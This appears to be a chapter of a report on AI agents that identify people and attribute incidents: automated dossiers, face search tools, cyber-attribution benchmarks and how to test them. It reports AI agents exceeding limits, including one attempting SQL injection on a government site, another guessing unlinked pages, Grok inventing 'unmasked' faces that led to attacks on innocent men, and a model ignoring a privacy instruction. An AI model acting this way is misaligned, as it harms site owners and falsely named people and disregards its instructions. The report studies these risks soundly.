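### Errors that look like discoveries

Antipov reports that almost 97% of the volunteers who completed the questionnaire found at least one mistake in their dossier. In a closer check of 20 dossiers, about 3% of the statements were false, and roughly another 2% could not be confidently judged true or false.

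A low error rate and a high share of flawed dossiers are compatible, because a dossier makes so many statements. If each statement has an independent 3% chance of being false, the chance that a dossier of n statements has at least one error is:

1 − 0.97ⁿ

This reaches 97% at about 115 statements, which would not be many for a text of 12,800 words. A dossier with 200 statements would contain about six false ones and four that nobody could confirm or refute.

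Most of the mistakes were minor, but 爱范儿 reports that volunteers judged that 13% of the false statements they assessed could cause serious harm. If that share applies to all errors, forty dossiers of 200 statements each would contain about 240 false statements, about 31 of which could cause serious harm, or nearly one for each person on the hospital shift.

In one dossier, the agent concluded that a Facebook account a family had made for its cat belonged to the volunteer's sister. In another, it wrongly accused the volunteer of exaggerating professional achievements. The volunteer said such an accusation could destroy a career.

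The agent arrived at both the false sister and the real hidden relatives by noticing an account or record that seemed to belong to the family and drawing a conclusion that nobody had stated publicly. The volunteer could tell them apart at once, but an employer or a suspicious partner could not. Such a reader may also have found the first twenty statements true and so be inclined to believe the twenty-first.

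Errors of this kind can also multiply. If an agent mistakes a namesake's account for the subject's, it may copy the namesake's job, city and bankruptcy into the dossier. These details will agree with one another because they all describe the same person, and that agreement can look like corroboration. Catching the mistake requires checking what links the account to the subject, since checking the bankruptcy would only confirm a real event in the namesake's life.

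### Planting false clues

One volunteer tried to mislead the agent with false clues. According to 爱范儿, the clues had to be reversible and hard for other people to notice. They included thanking an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgments, changing the birth year and hometown on social media profiles, and changing internship dates on LinkedIn.

The agent cross-checked the details against other sources and wrote in the dossier that the subject was engaged in deliberate, mild obfuscation. The only effect came from the invented girlfriend, which made the agent spend 5% more of its budget, or about $5 on a $100 dossier. At that rate, it would take more than 400 equally effective inventions to raise the price to the $2,200 that human work would cost.

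A trial on one person can't show that decoys never work. The decoys here were small lies about facts that older pages probably still recorded correctly, and someone who had kept a consistent false birth year for a decade might do better. The trial does show a risk in using decoys, since a note about deliberate obfuscation could make an innocent person look suspicious to whoever ordered the dossier.

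### How face search works

Sometimes the investigator has a photograph but no name. A face search system finds the face in the photograph and turns it into an embedding, a vector like those used to compare texts, so that pictures of the same person get similar vectors.

The system's operator has already computed vectors for a large index of photographs collected from the web. A search compares the new photograph's vector with those in the index and returns the pictures whose similarity exceeds a threshold, usually with links to the pages they came from. Any name comes from the caption or profile beside a matching picture, not from the vector. The search links one picture to others, and identifying the person depends on whether a linked page names them correctly.

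PimEyes is a face search engine that lets users upload a photograph of a face to find other pictures of that person online. Michigan Public (2023) reported that it finds pictures many people didn't know existed, such as ones showing them in the background of a restaurant or at a concert. Some results showed the wrong person. The company presents PimEyes as a way for people to monitor their own presence online, but critics have called it a tool for stalkers.

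Clearview AI sells face search to police and other government bodies. The company says its index holds more than 70 billion images from news sites, public social media pages, mugshot collections and similar sources, according to Antipov (2026), in *Оруэлл о таком даже не подозревал*. A larger index is more likely to include the person being searched for, but it also contains more people who look like them.

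The table shows the effect of a larger index on a hypothetical system that wrongly accepts one in a billion comparisons between different people. It assumes that the person appears in 20 pictures in the index and that the system finds them all. Clearview claimed 3 billion images in its earlier years.

| Images in the index | Correct pictures returned | Pictures of other people returned | Precision |
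|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 20 | about 3 | 87% |
| 70 billion | 20 | about 70 | 22% |

The one-in-a-billion rate is invented for the example, and real rates depend on lighting, angle and image quality. One look-alike with many photographs online could also account for most of the wrong results. A stricter threshold would remove many of the wrong results but also some correct ones, such as photographs taken in poor light or twenty years earlier.

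### When the right face is missing

Clearview once tested its system by searching for lawmakers, whose pictures it said were in its database. In *Hey Clearview, Your Misleading PR Campaign Doesn’t Make Your Face Surveillance Product*, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked how often the system returns a false match when police search for someone whose photograph isn't in the database, and whether errors are more common for people of color. It also argued that accuracy is likely to be worse in real use than in such a test, because of poor photographs, bad lighting and the biases of the people using the system.

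A face search is most dangerous when the person is not in the database, because every result then shows somebody else. Clearview's test could not show how often that happens if, as the company said, all the lawmakers were in its database.

An empty result is hard to interpret too. BuzzFeed News quoted a man who had tried Clearview on his own photographs and got no matches, when the company claimed to have more than 3 billion images. Either the index didn't include him or the system failed to recognize him, and a user can't tell which.

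Having a person compare the faces is a weaker safeguard than it seems. A face search picks the most similar faces out of billions, so even a wrong match will probably look convincing. An investigator who confirms the resemblance has mostly repeated the search's comparison. Better evidence would come from something the search did not use, such as proof of where the matched person was when the photo was taken.

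### Why a chatbot is a different tool

General vision-language models can describe a face in detail, but their developers train many of them to refuse to identify strangers. Even without that training, they would be poor at the task. A model may recognize a film star whose face appeared beside the same name thousands of times in its training data, but it has no index to search for a private person who appears in three photographs on a rowing club's website.

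A model can still help to identify someone from details in a picture other than the face. It can read a name badge or a race number, recognize a school uniform and search for the event. If a user also gives an agent access to a face search service, the model does not have to recognize anyone. The service can supply the index of faces that the model lacks, and the agent can open the linked pages, extract a name and begin a dossier.

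### Products that start from a name or a face

Companies already sell automated research on named people. Nyne advertises that its *Intelligence Dossier* can produce a briefing on any person in under 60 seconds, with a career history, social media accounts, "personality insights" and suggested conversation strategies. On the product's form, Nyne advises customers to add a company or city when the name is common, since a name alone may match several people. The 60-second figure is Nyne's own, and it doesn't show that the briefings are accurate.

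In September 2026, WIRED revealed that Clearview had built a prototype, InquiryIQ, that begins with a face. Antipov explains that the evidence came from files that Clearview's login page sent to any visitor's browser before login. The files contained thousands of lines of interface code, with instructions and warnings, but not the software on Clearview's servers. They therefore show what the company designed the tool to do, but not how well it works.

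An investigator first runs an ordinary Clearview face search and selects the useful results. They can add the person's age, sex, race, hair color and eye color, which, according to the interface, will help the AI make more accurate decisions. InquiryIQ then searches the web for pages and images, opens them and runs face recognition on the photographs it finds. It assembles the results into a "Candidate Graph" of possible identities and connections, which can include addresses, phone numbers, employers, social media accounts, aliases, arrest records and associates.

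The prototype offered a choice of language models, including some from xAI and some available through Amazon's Bedrock service. Clearview said the choice was there so its own developers could compare models, and that it had not yet decided whether any of them was suitable. It also said no police had used the tool. In Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*, the company describes InquiryIQ as an "analyst assistant" that would reduce repetitive online research.

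Combining the two steps also combines their errors. If the face search picks the right person nine times in ten, and 97% of the statements in a dossier are true of the person it describes, about 87% of all statements will be true of the person in the photograph. Most of the errors will be in the one dossier in ten that gives a largely accurate account of the wrong person. The other nine will each contain a few mistakes.

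InquiryIQ's later steps may not reveal the mistake in that tenth case. A look-alike will often share the age, sex, race and hair color that the investigator entered. When the tool runs face recognition on newly found pictures, the look-alike's face will match again for the same reason it matched the first time. The investigator could then treat ten matching photographs as independent evidence, although they all repeat the same mistake.

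The interface warns that accounts, demographic details and arrest records found automatically may be wrong, and it requires investigators to confirm that they have independently verified a result before adding it to a profile. How much this helps depends on how they verify it. Finding an arrest record in a court database shows that the arrest took place, but the investigator also needs evidence that the person arrested is the one in the original photograph.

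Clearview argues that automation could produce clearer records of how investigators reached their conclusions. Antipov notes that for this, the system would have to log its queries, the models it used, the pages it found and the order in which it followed them. A defense lawyer could then use the log to trace a false address to the page it came from and the face match that led there. Investigators who click through dozens of websites by hand rarely leave such a complete record.

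## Working out who was behind an incident

Attributing an incident, such as a cyberattack, a shooting or a leak, involves several levels of responsibility. The table shows what these levels might be for the leak of patient records at tramline7's hospital.

| Level | Possible evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | A log shows that someone copied 8,000 records at 3:12 a.m. | How they got access |
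| By what means | They used a technician's password on a laboratory computer | Who was at the keyboard |
| By whose hand | A camera shows the technician at that computer | Whether anyone asked for the records |
| On whose orders | Messages show a data broker offering to pay for them | Whether the broker had a client |

Each piece of evidence could be completely reliable and still not be enough to settle the next question. For example, a login log doesn't identify the person using the account, because it would look the same if a colleague had borrowed the password.

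Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, divide the investigation of a hack in a similar way. Technical analysts work out how the intruders got in, operational analysts reconstruct the wider campaign and the attacker's profile, and senior analysts and officials judge who was responsible and why. Uncertainty usually grows from one stage to the next, because forensic traces can show how a program entered a network but rarely why someone sent it.

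Investigators also have to allow for deliberate deception. A person planning an attack expects an investigation and may leave evidence that points to someone else, whereas the landmarks used to locate a photograph were not put there to mislead. Investigators therefore have to consider both how well each clue fits a suspect and how easily another person could have produced it.

### The clues in a cyberattack

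Attackers reuse their tools because writing new ones takes time. Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, shared key modules with a later spying program called Duqu. The code was not widely available, so researchers were reasonably certain that the same people had written both. Code that many attackers use is much weaker evidence, just as knowing that a Netflix subscriber had rated a popular film did little to identify them.

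Infrastructure, such as servers and domain names, can link one attack to another and sometimes to a person. Rid and Buchanan describe how a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike traced a hacker's username to a name using registration data. The person's online photo albums showed military hats and buildings, which led the researcher to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. The researcher had combined deanonymization and geolocation to link the hacker to an organization. Some other security companies were more skeptical of research on individual hackers.

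The hours when attackers are active can suggest where they work. In a 2014 US indictment of five Chinese officers, prosecutors noted that the hackers' control system was active during Shanghai business hours and switched off at lunchtime, overnight and on weekends. This is good evidence that the hackers kept office hours but weak evidence that they worked in Shanghai, since Singapore and Perth share its time zone.

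The choice of target suggests a motive, since thieves want credit card numbers and intelligence agencies want military and diplomatic plans. One spying program contained the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", which suggests that a government was behind it, but several governments would fit.

Mistakes can be more revealing than any of these. The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username he also used in a post asking for technical help, which included an email address with his real name. Anyone could have found that link, but the best evidence of a government's involvement is often secret. When hackers broke into US defense networks in the late 1990s, American investigators attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty by combining forensic traces with intercepted communications, human sources and overhead images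 of suspected buildings. A model limited to public information would have had only part of that evidence.

### Planting false clues for investigators

Rid and Buchanan warn that working hours are easy to fake, and that a sophisticated attacker can fake language clues fairly easily. Their example of language clues is Careto, a spying program that contained Spanish slang and a folder name with the Spanish word for "tests". Its developers had also used computers with Spanish-language settings. A native speaker would produce all three clues without trying, but a forger who wanted to look Spanish could produce them deliberately. In that case, the three clues would have a single cause, and finding the second and third would add little evidence of who the attacker was.

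A real forgery followed in 2018, when malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. The malware contained a hidden record of the software used to build it, and this record matched the one in a tool used by North Korean hackers. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that the record did not fit the program and that someone had copied it from that tool. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

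The best clues are hard to fake. Whoever built Stuxnet probably needed to test it on the same type of centrifuge that Iran used, which ruled out nearly everyone except a few governments. Copying another group's habits is much easier, because a public catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK lists the techniques that known groups use.

AI could make such imitation even easier. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) tests whether AI agents can use documented techniques to imitate five state-linked hacking groups in a simulated network with an AI defender. An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a group that runs long campaigns against chosen targets. The more closely an agent can follow a group's published profile, the weaker a match with that profile is as evidence of who carried out an attack.

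Recognizing a planted clue is a different skill from recognizing a group's style. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) tests them separately, with one task on identifying the known group that best fits the evidence and another on judging whether a given clue is intentionally misleading. A model that is very good at identifying groups could be especially easy to fool, because a careful forger supplies the features it relies on.

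### Naming a hacking group from a report

Most tests of models on cyber attribution start from a finished report by a security company. *CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024) took 50 reports that blamed a known group, replaced the names of the group and its campaign with placeholders, and asked models who was responsible. GPT-4 and the open-weight Llama 3 70B each named the right group for 52% of the reports.

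GPT-4's score rose to 86% when the researchers also counted plausible answers. In one such case, it named APT35 instead of MuddyWater, another group that operates from Iran. That answer might be good enough for a diplomat deciding which country to complain to, but it would give a prosecutor the wrong suspects. In another case, GPT-4 blamed the Russian group APT29 for an attack by the Chinese group APT41, partly because the group had been active since 2012.

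Later scores look lower, although the tests differ. *AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to turn 100 reports into lists of facts that referred to each group only as "they". GPT-5 named the right group for 39% of the lists, GPT-4o for 35% and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 31%. In *CyLens* (2025), GPT-4o scored 40% on a different set of cases, while a specialized model with only 8 billion parameters scored 84%. This gap suggests that specialist knowledge matters more on this task than general reasoning ability.

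The scoring rule can affect an attribution score more than the choice of model does. APT28 and Fancy Bear are two names for the same group, so a scoring program that requires an exact match will reject a correct answer that uses the other name. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on CTIBench and AthenaBench and found that attribution scores differed by up to 70 percentage points depending on whether they used CTIBench's strict rule, its lenient rule or AthenaBench's rule.

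The two benchmarks also ranked the ten models very differently. Their rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b, was 0.24, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Without ties, that would mean the benchmarks ranked the same model higher in about 28 of the 45 possible pairs, compared with about 22 by chance. A claim that one model is better than another at attribution therefore needs to specify the test and its scoring rule.

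### Inference or a remembered answer?

A model may name the right group by inference or because it had read the answer in the original report, just as it may when naming a person. To separate the two, Alam and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on reports from before and after its training data ended. GPT-4 was right on 58% of the older reports and 42% of the newer ones, and they concluded that memorization played some role.

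The evidence for this is weak. The percentages correspond to 18 of 31 older reports and 8 of 19 newer ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 1.5 and the smallest Llama model were right more often on the newer reports. A date cutoff also only ensures that a model hasn't seen the report itself, and the model can still remember the group if it appears in dozens of older reports. Human analysts also rely on what they remember about groups, and this is a legitimate part of the skill.

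Web search makes it even harder to tell what a score measures. It raised GPT-5's accuracy on AthenaBench from 39% to 63%. The researchers paraphrased the reports to make the answers harder to look up, but their sample question still contains the names of three malware families and several of the attackers' web addresses. A search for these would probably find a page that names the group, so the gain may come from looking up published attributions.

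These two tests mostly measure how well a model can match a description to published knowledge. The correct answers are the conclusions of security companies, so if a planted clue fooled the company, a model would have to make the same mistake to be marked correct. Every report also has a known group as its answer, so neither test measures whether a model can recognize a group that nobody has named before.

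*CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) is closer to an analyst's work. Models must select relevant articles, search for further sources and write an account of who was behind an incident and what caused it. The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls this the most realistic evaluation it covers, because analysts judge the reports on criteria such as factual accuracy and whether the stated confidence is appropriate. The survey also reports that good scores on structured tests did not predict good performance on this open-ended work.

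### Reconstructing the attack itself

A victim with no published report has to work out what happened from raw logs. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 56 attacks from published reports, generated 16.4 million log records and built 370 cases with different amounts of logging. AI agents investigated unverified leads and had to cite the records that supported each finding.

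On average, eleven models found sufficient evidence for 44% of the attackers' actions that could be recovered from the logs, but cited sufficient evidence for only 25%. An agent may therefore have retrieved the proof of an action without citing it, so whoever checks the report has to find it again.

*CyberClear* (2026) sets the harder task of reconstructing a complete attack chain from long security logs, and reports that advanced multi-agent systems still struggled. A software framework that made the agents accumulate evidence and check their conclusions improved the results. Reconstruction comes before attribution, so an agent that misses the step in which the intruders downloaded their tools also misses the best clue to their identity.

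### Strikes and shootings on video

Investigators of a strike or a shooting usually begin with footage that witnesses posted online. They establish where it was filmed by geolocation, and then when. Shadows give the height of the sun:

tan(sun's angle above the horizon) = height of object / length of shadow

If a video shows a six-meter lamppost casting a six-meter shadow, the sun was 45 degrees above the horizon. At a known place on a known date, that happens at most twice, and the shadow's direction shows whether it was morning or afternoon. The video must have been filmed before it was uploaded, and a copy posted before the incident would show that the video is of some other event.

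Sound helps to locate an explosion recorded in several videos. It travels at about 340 meters per second, so a camera that records the bang two seconds after the flash was about 680 meters from the explosion. If the camera's position is known, that distance can be drawn as a circle around it on a map. The circles from two cameras normally cross at two points, and a third camera or a visible landmark can show which point is right.

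Investigators identify the weapon by comparing fragments, serial numbers and damage with known examples. They may recognize the unit from vehicle markings, uniforms or soldiers' own posts. These steps are easy to confuse. A missile fragment may identify the model, but several armies may own that model. A unit that had the missile and was within range is a suspect, but investigators need further evidence to show that it fired.

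After Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was shot down over Ukraine in 2014, public photographs and videos helped investigators trace the missile launcher to a Russian army brigade. In 2022, a Dutch court convicted three men of murder for their part in the attack. But in 2023, after nearly nine years of work, the international investigation team still hadn't conclusively identified who fired the missile, and it reported that it didn't have enough evidence to prosecute the launcher's crew.

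Geolocation benchmarks test models on only the first of these steps. The Columbia Journalism Review trial also tested whether models could identify the date and the photographer. Neither requires a model to synchronize videos, identify a weapon from a fragment or connect the weapon to a unit. A high geolocation score is therefore little evidence that a model could work out who carried out a strike.

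### Counting one source twice

Suppose the investigators at tramline7's hospital consider three explanations for the leak: an employee copied the records, a criminal gang called Heron stole them, or another group stole them while imitating Heron. The investigators start by giving these explanations probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%.

A security company then reports that a program on the hospital's server matches Heron's code. The investigators put the chance of such a match at 80% if Heron was behind the attack, and also at 80% if an imitator was. They put it at 10% if an employee was, because the match would then require a coincidence, such as an old, unrelated infection. Bayes' rule multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the chance of the evidence under that explanation, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

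| | Employee | Heron | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of a code match | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| After counting the match once | 16% | 63% | 21% |
| After counting it twice | 2% | 73% | 24% |

The last row shows the result if a second company also blames Heron and the investigators treat its report as new evidence. If the second company had only read the first company's report, the investigators have learned nothing new and the third row is still correct. Counting the match twice cuts the estimated chance that an employee was responsible from about one in six to one in forty-four. The hospital might then stop checking which staff accounts opened the records, even though that check could settle the question.

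Heron remains three times as likely as the imitator in every row. The match is equally likely under both explanations, so repeating it can't distinguish them. Distinguishing them would take evidence that an imitator could not easily copy, such as an unpublished part of Heron's code.

An AI agent could easily make the same mistake, because a web search may return ten articles that all trace back to one report. Counting them as ten independent sources would make the conclusion look much stronger than it is. The agent, or whoever checks its work, needs to find out where each article got its information.

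### When the public names the wrong person

Two bombs killed three people at the Boston Marathon on April 15, 2013, and Reddit users began searching photographs of the crowd for suspicious men with bags. Three days later, the *New York Post* ran a front-page photograph of two men under the headline "Bag Men". Both were local runners who had nothing to do with the attack. Carrying a bag was almost worthless as evidence of guilt. If 2,000 people in the crowd had bags and two of them were the bombers, a person with a bag had a one in 1,000 chance of being guilty.

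After the FBI released pictures of the actual suspects, Reddit users decided that one of them looked like a university student who had been missing for a month. A claim that police had named the student over the radio then spread on Twitter, and each repetition seemed to confirm it. The student had no connection with the bombing and was found dead several days later. Reddit apologized to the family.

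People can now also make this mistake with image generators. On January 7, 2026, a masked immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) describes how people on X asked the chatbot Grok to "unmask" the agent, and how a picture of a bare face, apparently generated by Grok, began to circulate with a name attached. A report by the news agency AFP, carried by RNZ (2026), found dozens of posts with such images.

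A model asked to remove the mask from a photograph of a masked face has to invent the mouth and chin, because the photograph doesn't show them. It produces a face that fits the visible parts and resembles faces in its training data. Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that AI enhancement tends to "hallucinate facial details" and can give a clear picture that is useless for identification. Gizmodo compared the value of such a picture to that of a random photograph from the internet.

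The name led to attacks on at least two men who shared it but had no link to the shooting, the owner of a Missouri gun shop and the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. PolitiFact noted that the gun shop owner resembled the generated face, which may have made the accusation more convincing. But many people will resemble any plausible face, so a face search on a generated one could return some of them as matches.

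Goldin (2026), in *Minneapolis shooting prompts spread of misrepresented and fabricated images online*, reports that people also shared photographs that they wrongly said showed the victim, Good. In CP24's *Here’s how AI enhanced photos created fake news surrounding the Minnesota shootings* (2026), Giancarlo Fiorella, Bellingcat's research director, said that the misuse of AI image-sharpening tools had played a significant role in spreading misinformation after recent shootings in Minneapolis.

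The agent's real name came from more ordinary public information. Vice President JD Vance said a car had dragged the same agent the previous June. According to PolitiFact, the details matched a federal court filing that named the officer. The *Star Tribune*, whose publisher had been falsely accused, was among the news organizations that identified the agent.

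## What a sound test of these capabilities has to measure

Reporters exposed the false accusations in Minneapolis because the shooting was national news. If an agent wrongly tells an employer that a technician is tramline7, probably nobody will check. Testers can count such errors only if they know the right answer in every case, which is hard to get when people are hiding their identity.

Ko and colleagues reported a success rate for the Netflix test, where they had built each match themselves. For the AOL logs, they reported only the number of names they could confirm from public evidence. That count is not a success rate, and it overrepresents people with a large public record because their names are the easiest to confirm.

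### Where the right answers come from

Researchers have tried five ways of getting a reliable answer key, and each one makes the test unrealistic in some way.

| Source of the answers | Main distortion |
|---|---|
| Public profiles with identifying details removed | The owners weren't hiding, so they left more clues |
| One account split into two | The halves are more alike than two real accounts would be |
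| Invented people | Their records are tidier than real ones |
| Consenting volunteers | People with the most to hide may stay away |
| The organization that holds the data | It has to cooperate, and it may judge only some of the matches |

When Lermen and colleagues cleaned up public profiles, they removed any detail that would lead straight to the owner if someone searched for it, such as a personal website. The name of a local café could stay, because a search for it finds the café and not its customers. This rule largely sets the difficulty of the test, since an agent can simply look up a username if the rule is too loose and has nothing to reason from if it is too strict. Testers should publish their rule with the score and try an ordinary search on the remaining details.

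Success on such material may not carry over to carefully anonymized documents. Lermen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models identified people well from Wikipedia text, but even the best models struggled with anonymized court decisions.

Splitting accounts into separate profiles lets evaluators know the correct matches with certainty for thousands of users. But Lermen and colleagues required at least three years of activity, which excludes accounts that people open to ask one embarrassing question and then abandon.

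A test can use invented people, who can't be harmed and whose creators know everything about them. *Kierston & KierstonBench* (2026) simulates the city of Allentown, Pennsylvania, including records of bank cards, car loans and the phone masts that handled each call. No researcher could ethically collect such records on a real city, though they go well beyond public information. Models receive a warning that a person may have no device or account in a dataset, so finding nothing does not prove absence, and an instruction to abstain when the only evidence is ambiguous proximity.

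Wen and Li combined invented text with real people. They mixed 50 of their synthetic interviews with 50 real ones and had 30 people judge which were real. The judges were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing. This shows that the synthetic interviews read like real ones, but not that their clues are as hard to trace as those in real interviews.

Volunteers can confirm facts that aren't recorded anywhere. One of the dossiers by Paleka and colleagues gave a home address that the agent had worked out from a family's email domain, which contained the house number and an abbreviation of the street name. An answer key built from web pages would probably have lacked that address. But volunteers may judge statements about themselves too kindly or too harshly. *Social-HUMINT* (2026), a pilot study of what Facebook and LinkedIn reveal, found high agreement with its inferences among 14 cybersecurity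 professionals, and recommends independent checks to reduce this bias. The 14 also came from one professional network, so they were not typical users.

The organization that released a dataset usually knows whose records are in it, so it can check suspected matches. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) relied on this for search data prepared under the EU's Digital Markets Act. In a motivated intruder test, people act as a determined outsider and try to identify someone. The testers started from 98,501 known individuals and found 1,972 suspected matches in the data (2.0%). Google's parent company, Alphabet, was to judge whether suspected matches were right only if an attack strategy produced at least ten. When the testers instead started from the searches and tried to identify the person, they found two suspected matches, so Alphabet never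 judged them.

The rate of suspected matches was 0.45% when a person made the final review and 2.86% when nobody did. Human reviewers may have rejected most of the weak matches, but the two groups of targets also differed. Suspected matches are unconfirmed, so their rate partly reflects how cautious the testers were.

The answer key can be wrong too. *MExAS* (2026), a benchmark in which agents have to find every document that meets a description, had another model judge 1,000 results that its key marked as false. The model found that 58.5% of them were correct. Keys that match accounts to people have similar gaps. Lermen and colleagues found four Hacker News accounts that evidently belonged to people in their test but weren't linked from the LinkedIn profiles. An agent that found one of these accounts would have been marked wrong. Testers should therefore check a sample of the apparent errors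 by hand before publishing a precision figure.

### When most targets have no match

Nearly all these tests use targets who can be found. Outside a test, most of the accounts that someone searches for may have no match in the pool, which lowers precision. Lermen and colleagues give the formula, with π for the match rate:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

- TPR, the true positive rate, is another name for recall.
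- FMR, the false match rate, is the share of targets with a match for whom the system gives a wrong name.
- FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of targets without a match for whom it gives any name at all.

Suppose a system has a true positive rate of 50%, a false match rate of 5% and a false positive identification rate of 1%, and someone runs it on a million accounts.

| Match rate | Right names | Wrong names, match exists | Wrong names, no match exists | Precision |
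|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 250,000 | 25,000 | 5,000 | 89% |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 500 | 9,900 | 32% |
| 0.0001 | 50 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.5% |

The system is identical in every row. With an error rate of 1%, it produces about 200 false names for each correct one when only one account in 10,000 has a match.

A searcher can require more confidence before accepting a name. Lermen and colleagues measured how much this lowers recall by adding 5,000 Reddit users who had no match among the 10,000 candidates. They report that their attack still had at least 9% recall at 90% precision when only one target in 10,000 had a match. For this test they left out the attack's final tournament, because it ranks all the targets together and would have needed too many expensive reruns.

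That 9% is much less certain than it looks. With so few matches, a single false identification among the 5,000 unmatched users would cut precision to about 4%, so the attack must have made none at the threshold used. Zero in 5,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.06%, at which precision would be around 1.5%. The absence of false identifications also explains why recall stopped falling as matches became rarer, because π drops out of the formula when the measured FPIR is zero. Showing 90% precision under these conditions would take an FPIR of about one in a million, and confirming that rate would take about three million unmatched accounts with no false identifications.

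Larger pools lower recall too. The table shows recall at 90% precision for the Hacker News test, in which every target had a match.

| Accounts in the pool | Search only | Search and reasoning | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 48% | 68% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 40% | 63% | Measured |
| 89,000 | 27% | 55% | Measured |
| 1 million | 12% | 45% | Extrapolated |
| 10 million | 0% | 36% | Extrapolated |
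| 100 million | 0% | 27% | Extrapolated |

The 45% is slightly below the 48% given earlier because Lermen and colleagues included smaller pools when they fitted their line. For the split Reddit accounts, they tested pools of no more than 10,000 candidates, extrapolated to about 35% at one million, and warned that the margin of error is large.

The extrapolations assume that recall keeps falling by the same number of points with each tenfold increase, but accuracy can also collapse suddenly, as in the example by Rocher and colleagues. Lermen and colleagues varied the size of the pool and the rarity of matches separately, while a real platform combines a huge pool with rare matches.

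Performance at very high precision is hard to measure even in a favorable test. The paper gives two figures for recall with the full pool of Hacker News accounts, probably from separate runs. They nearly agree at 90% precision (54% and 55%) but differ widely at 99% (45% and 33%). The 99% threshold depends on only four or five wrong matches, so one or two high-confidence errors can shift it substantially.

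### Memory and a changing web

It hardly matters to tramline7 whether a model inferred the name or remembered it from training, and Lermen and colleagues make the same point about privacy in general. To predict who else is at risk, though, evaluators need to know which it was, because a score that comes from memory applies to people whose posts were in the training data and is weak evidence about an account opened last month.

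The best protection against memorization is to test on material that has never been public, like the conference reviews that Desai and colleagues used, but few researchers can get it. Text published after a model's training ended is easier to find. However, as with the reports on hacking groups, a recent date rules out only the possibility that the model memorized the text itself.

Running the same cases with and without web access helps estimate how much the model already knew, as in Wen and Li's tests of open-weight models. They blocked the forum where the people had introduced themselves, but the models might still have found a copy of an introduction on another site.

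Web search makes scores hard to repeat, because pages disappear and search companies change their rankings. News coverage of a study can also put the answers online. Wen and Li gave every model the same search service, with at most ten searches per interview. This made the models easier to compare, but each score reflects both the model and the search service, and a better search engine might have found more people. Testers could save a fixed copy of the relevant pages instead, but an agent that thought of an unexpected query would then find nothing. It is sensible to use saved pages to compare models and the live web, with the date stated, to estimate the current risk.

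Live tests can also affect websites that have nothing to do with the study. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that were apparently trying to collect public data but probed government sites aggressively to get it. One agent tried a basic SQL injection on a US Department of Education site, which is an attempt to make the site's database run an outsider's commands. It failed, and the researchers found no case in these records of an agent obtaining information that wasn't public.

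If an agent broke into a site during a test, it could harm the site's owner, and its answer would no longer show what public information reveals. Paleka and colleagues' agent guessed the addresses of unlinked pages, which some people would already consider too intrusive. Testers should decide beforehand which methods are allowed, block the others and log every request.

### Confidence that means different things

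Searchers can use a model's confidence to discard wrong names, so a test should measure confidence as well as accuracy. Wen and Li asked models to label each name they proposed with a confidence level. For six strong configurations, precision differed by only 7 to 22 percentage points between "high" and "very high". For Gemini 3.1 Pro, names labeled "very high" were right 97% of the time, but those labeled "high" were right only 44% of the time. A searcher who accepted "high" names from Gemini because that threshold had worked for another model would have accepted many wrong ones.

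The meaning of a confidence label can also change when a model loses a tool. Without web search, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash became more cautious, and more than 93% of the names they were confident about were still right. DeepSeek-V4 Flash became overconfident, and the precision of the answers it labeled "very high" confidence fell from 99% to 55%.

Testers should choose the confidence threshold on one set of cases and report results on another. Otherwise the threshold will fit chance features of the test cases, and precision will look better than it is. For their split Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues tuned the attack on one dataset and used another for the final results. Testers should also choose the threshold and report results separately for each model and set of tools.

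Testers should also repeat the whole test. When Ko and colleagues gave Claude 4.5 two films to match against Netflix records, its average success rate over three samples was 53%, with a spread of 19 percentage points either way. GPT-5's spread was 5 points. A single run might have shown a very different gap between the two models.

### A refusal is not a failure to find the answer

Lermen and colleagues tested an agent on interviews with 33 scientists. They accepted nine of the names it gave and rejected two. They grouped the other 22 cases as "refusals or abstentions". If all 22 were refusals, the agent was right in nine of the 11 cases it attempted, or 82%, which would suggest that it is very capable but often refuses. If it tried all 33 and found too little evidence in 22, it succeeded in 27%, which would suggest that it usually can't identify the scientist.

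Refusals can also remove people from a test. In the split Reddit data, Lermen and colleagues dropped 83 users because a model refused to summarize comments it considered inappropriate. These users were a small share of the total, but people who write such comments may have more to lose from being identified.

Wen and Li's results show how misleading it would be to score refusals as inability. They ran 143 interviews with and without an instruction not to identify anyone.

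| Model | Correct names, no instruction | Correct names, privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest reasoning effort | 95% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 97% | 7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% | 48% |

Llama 4 Maverick was the worst of the four at identifying people, but it looks like the best in the last column because it did not follow the instruction.

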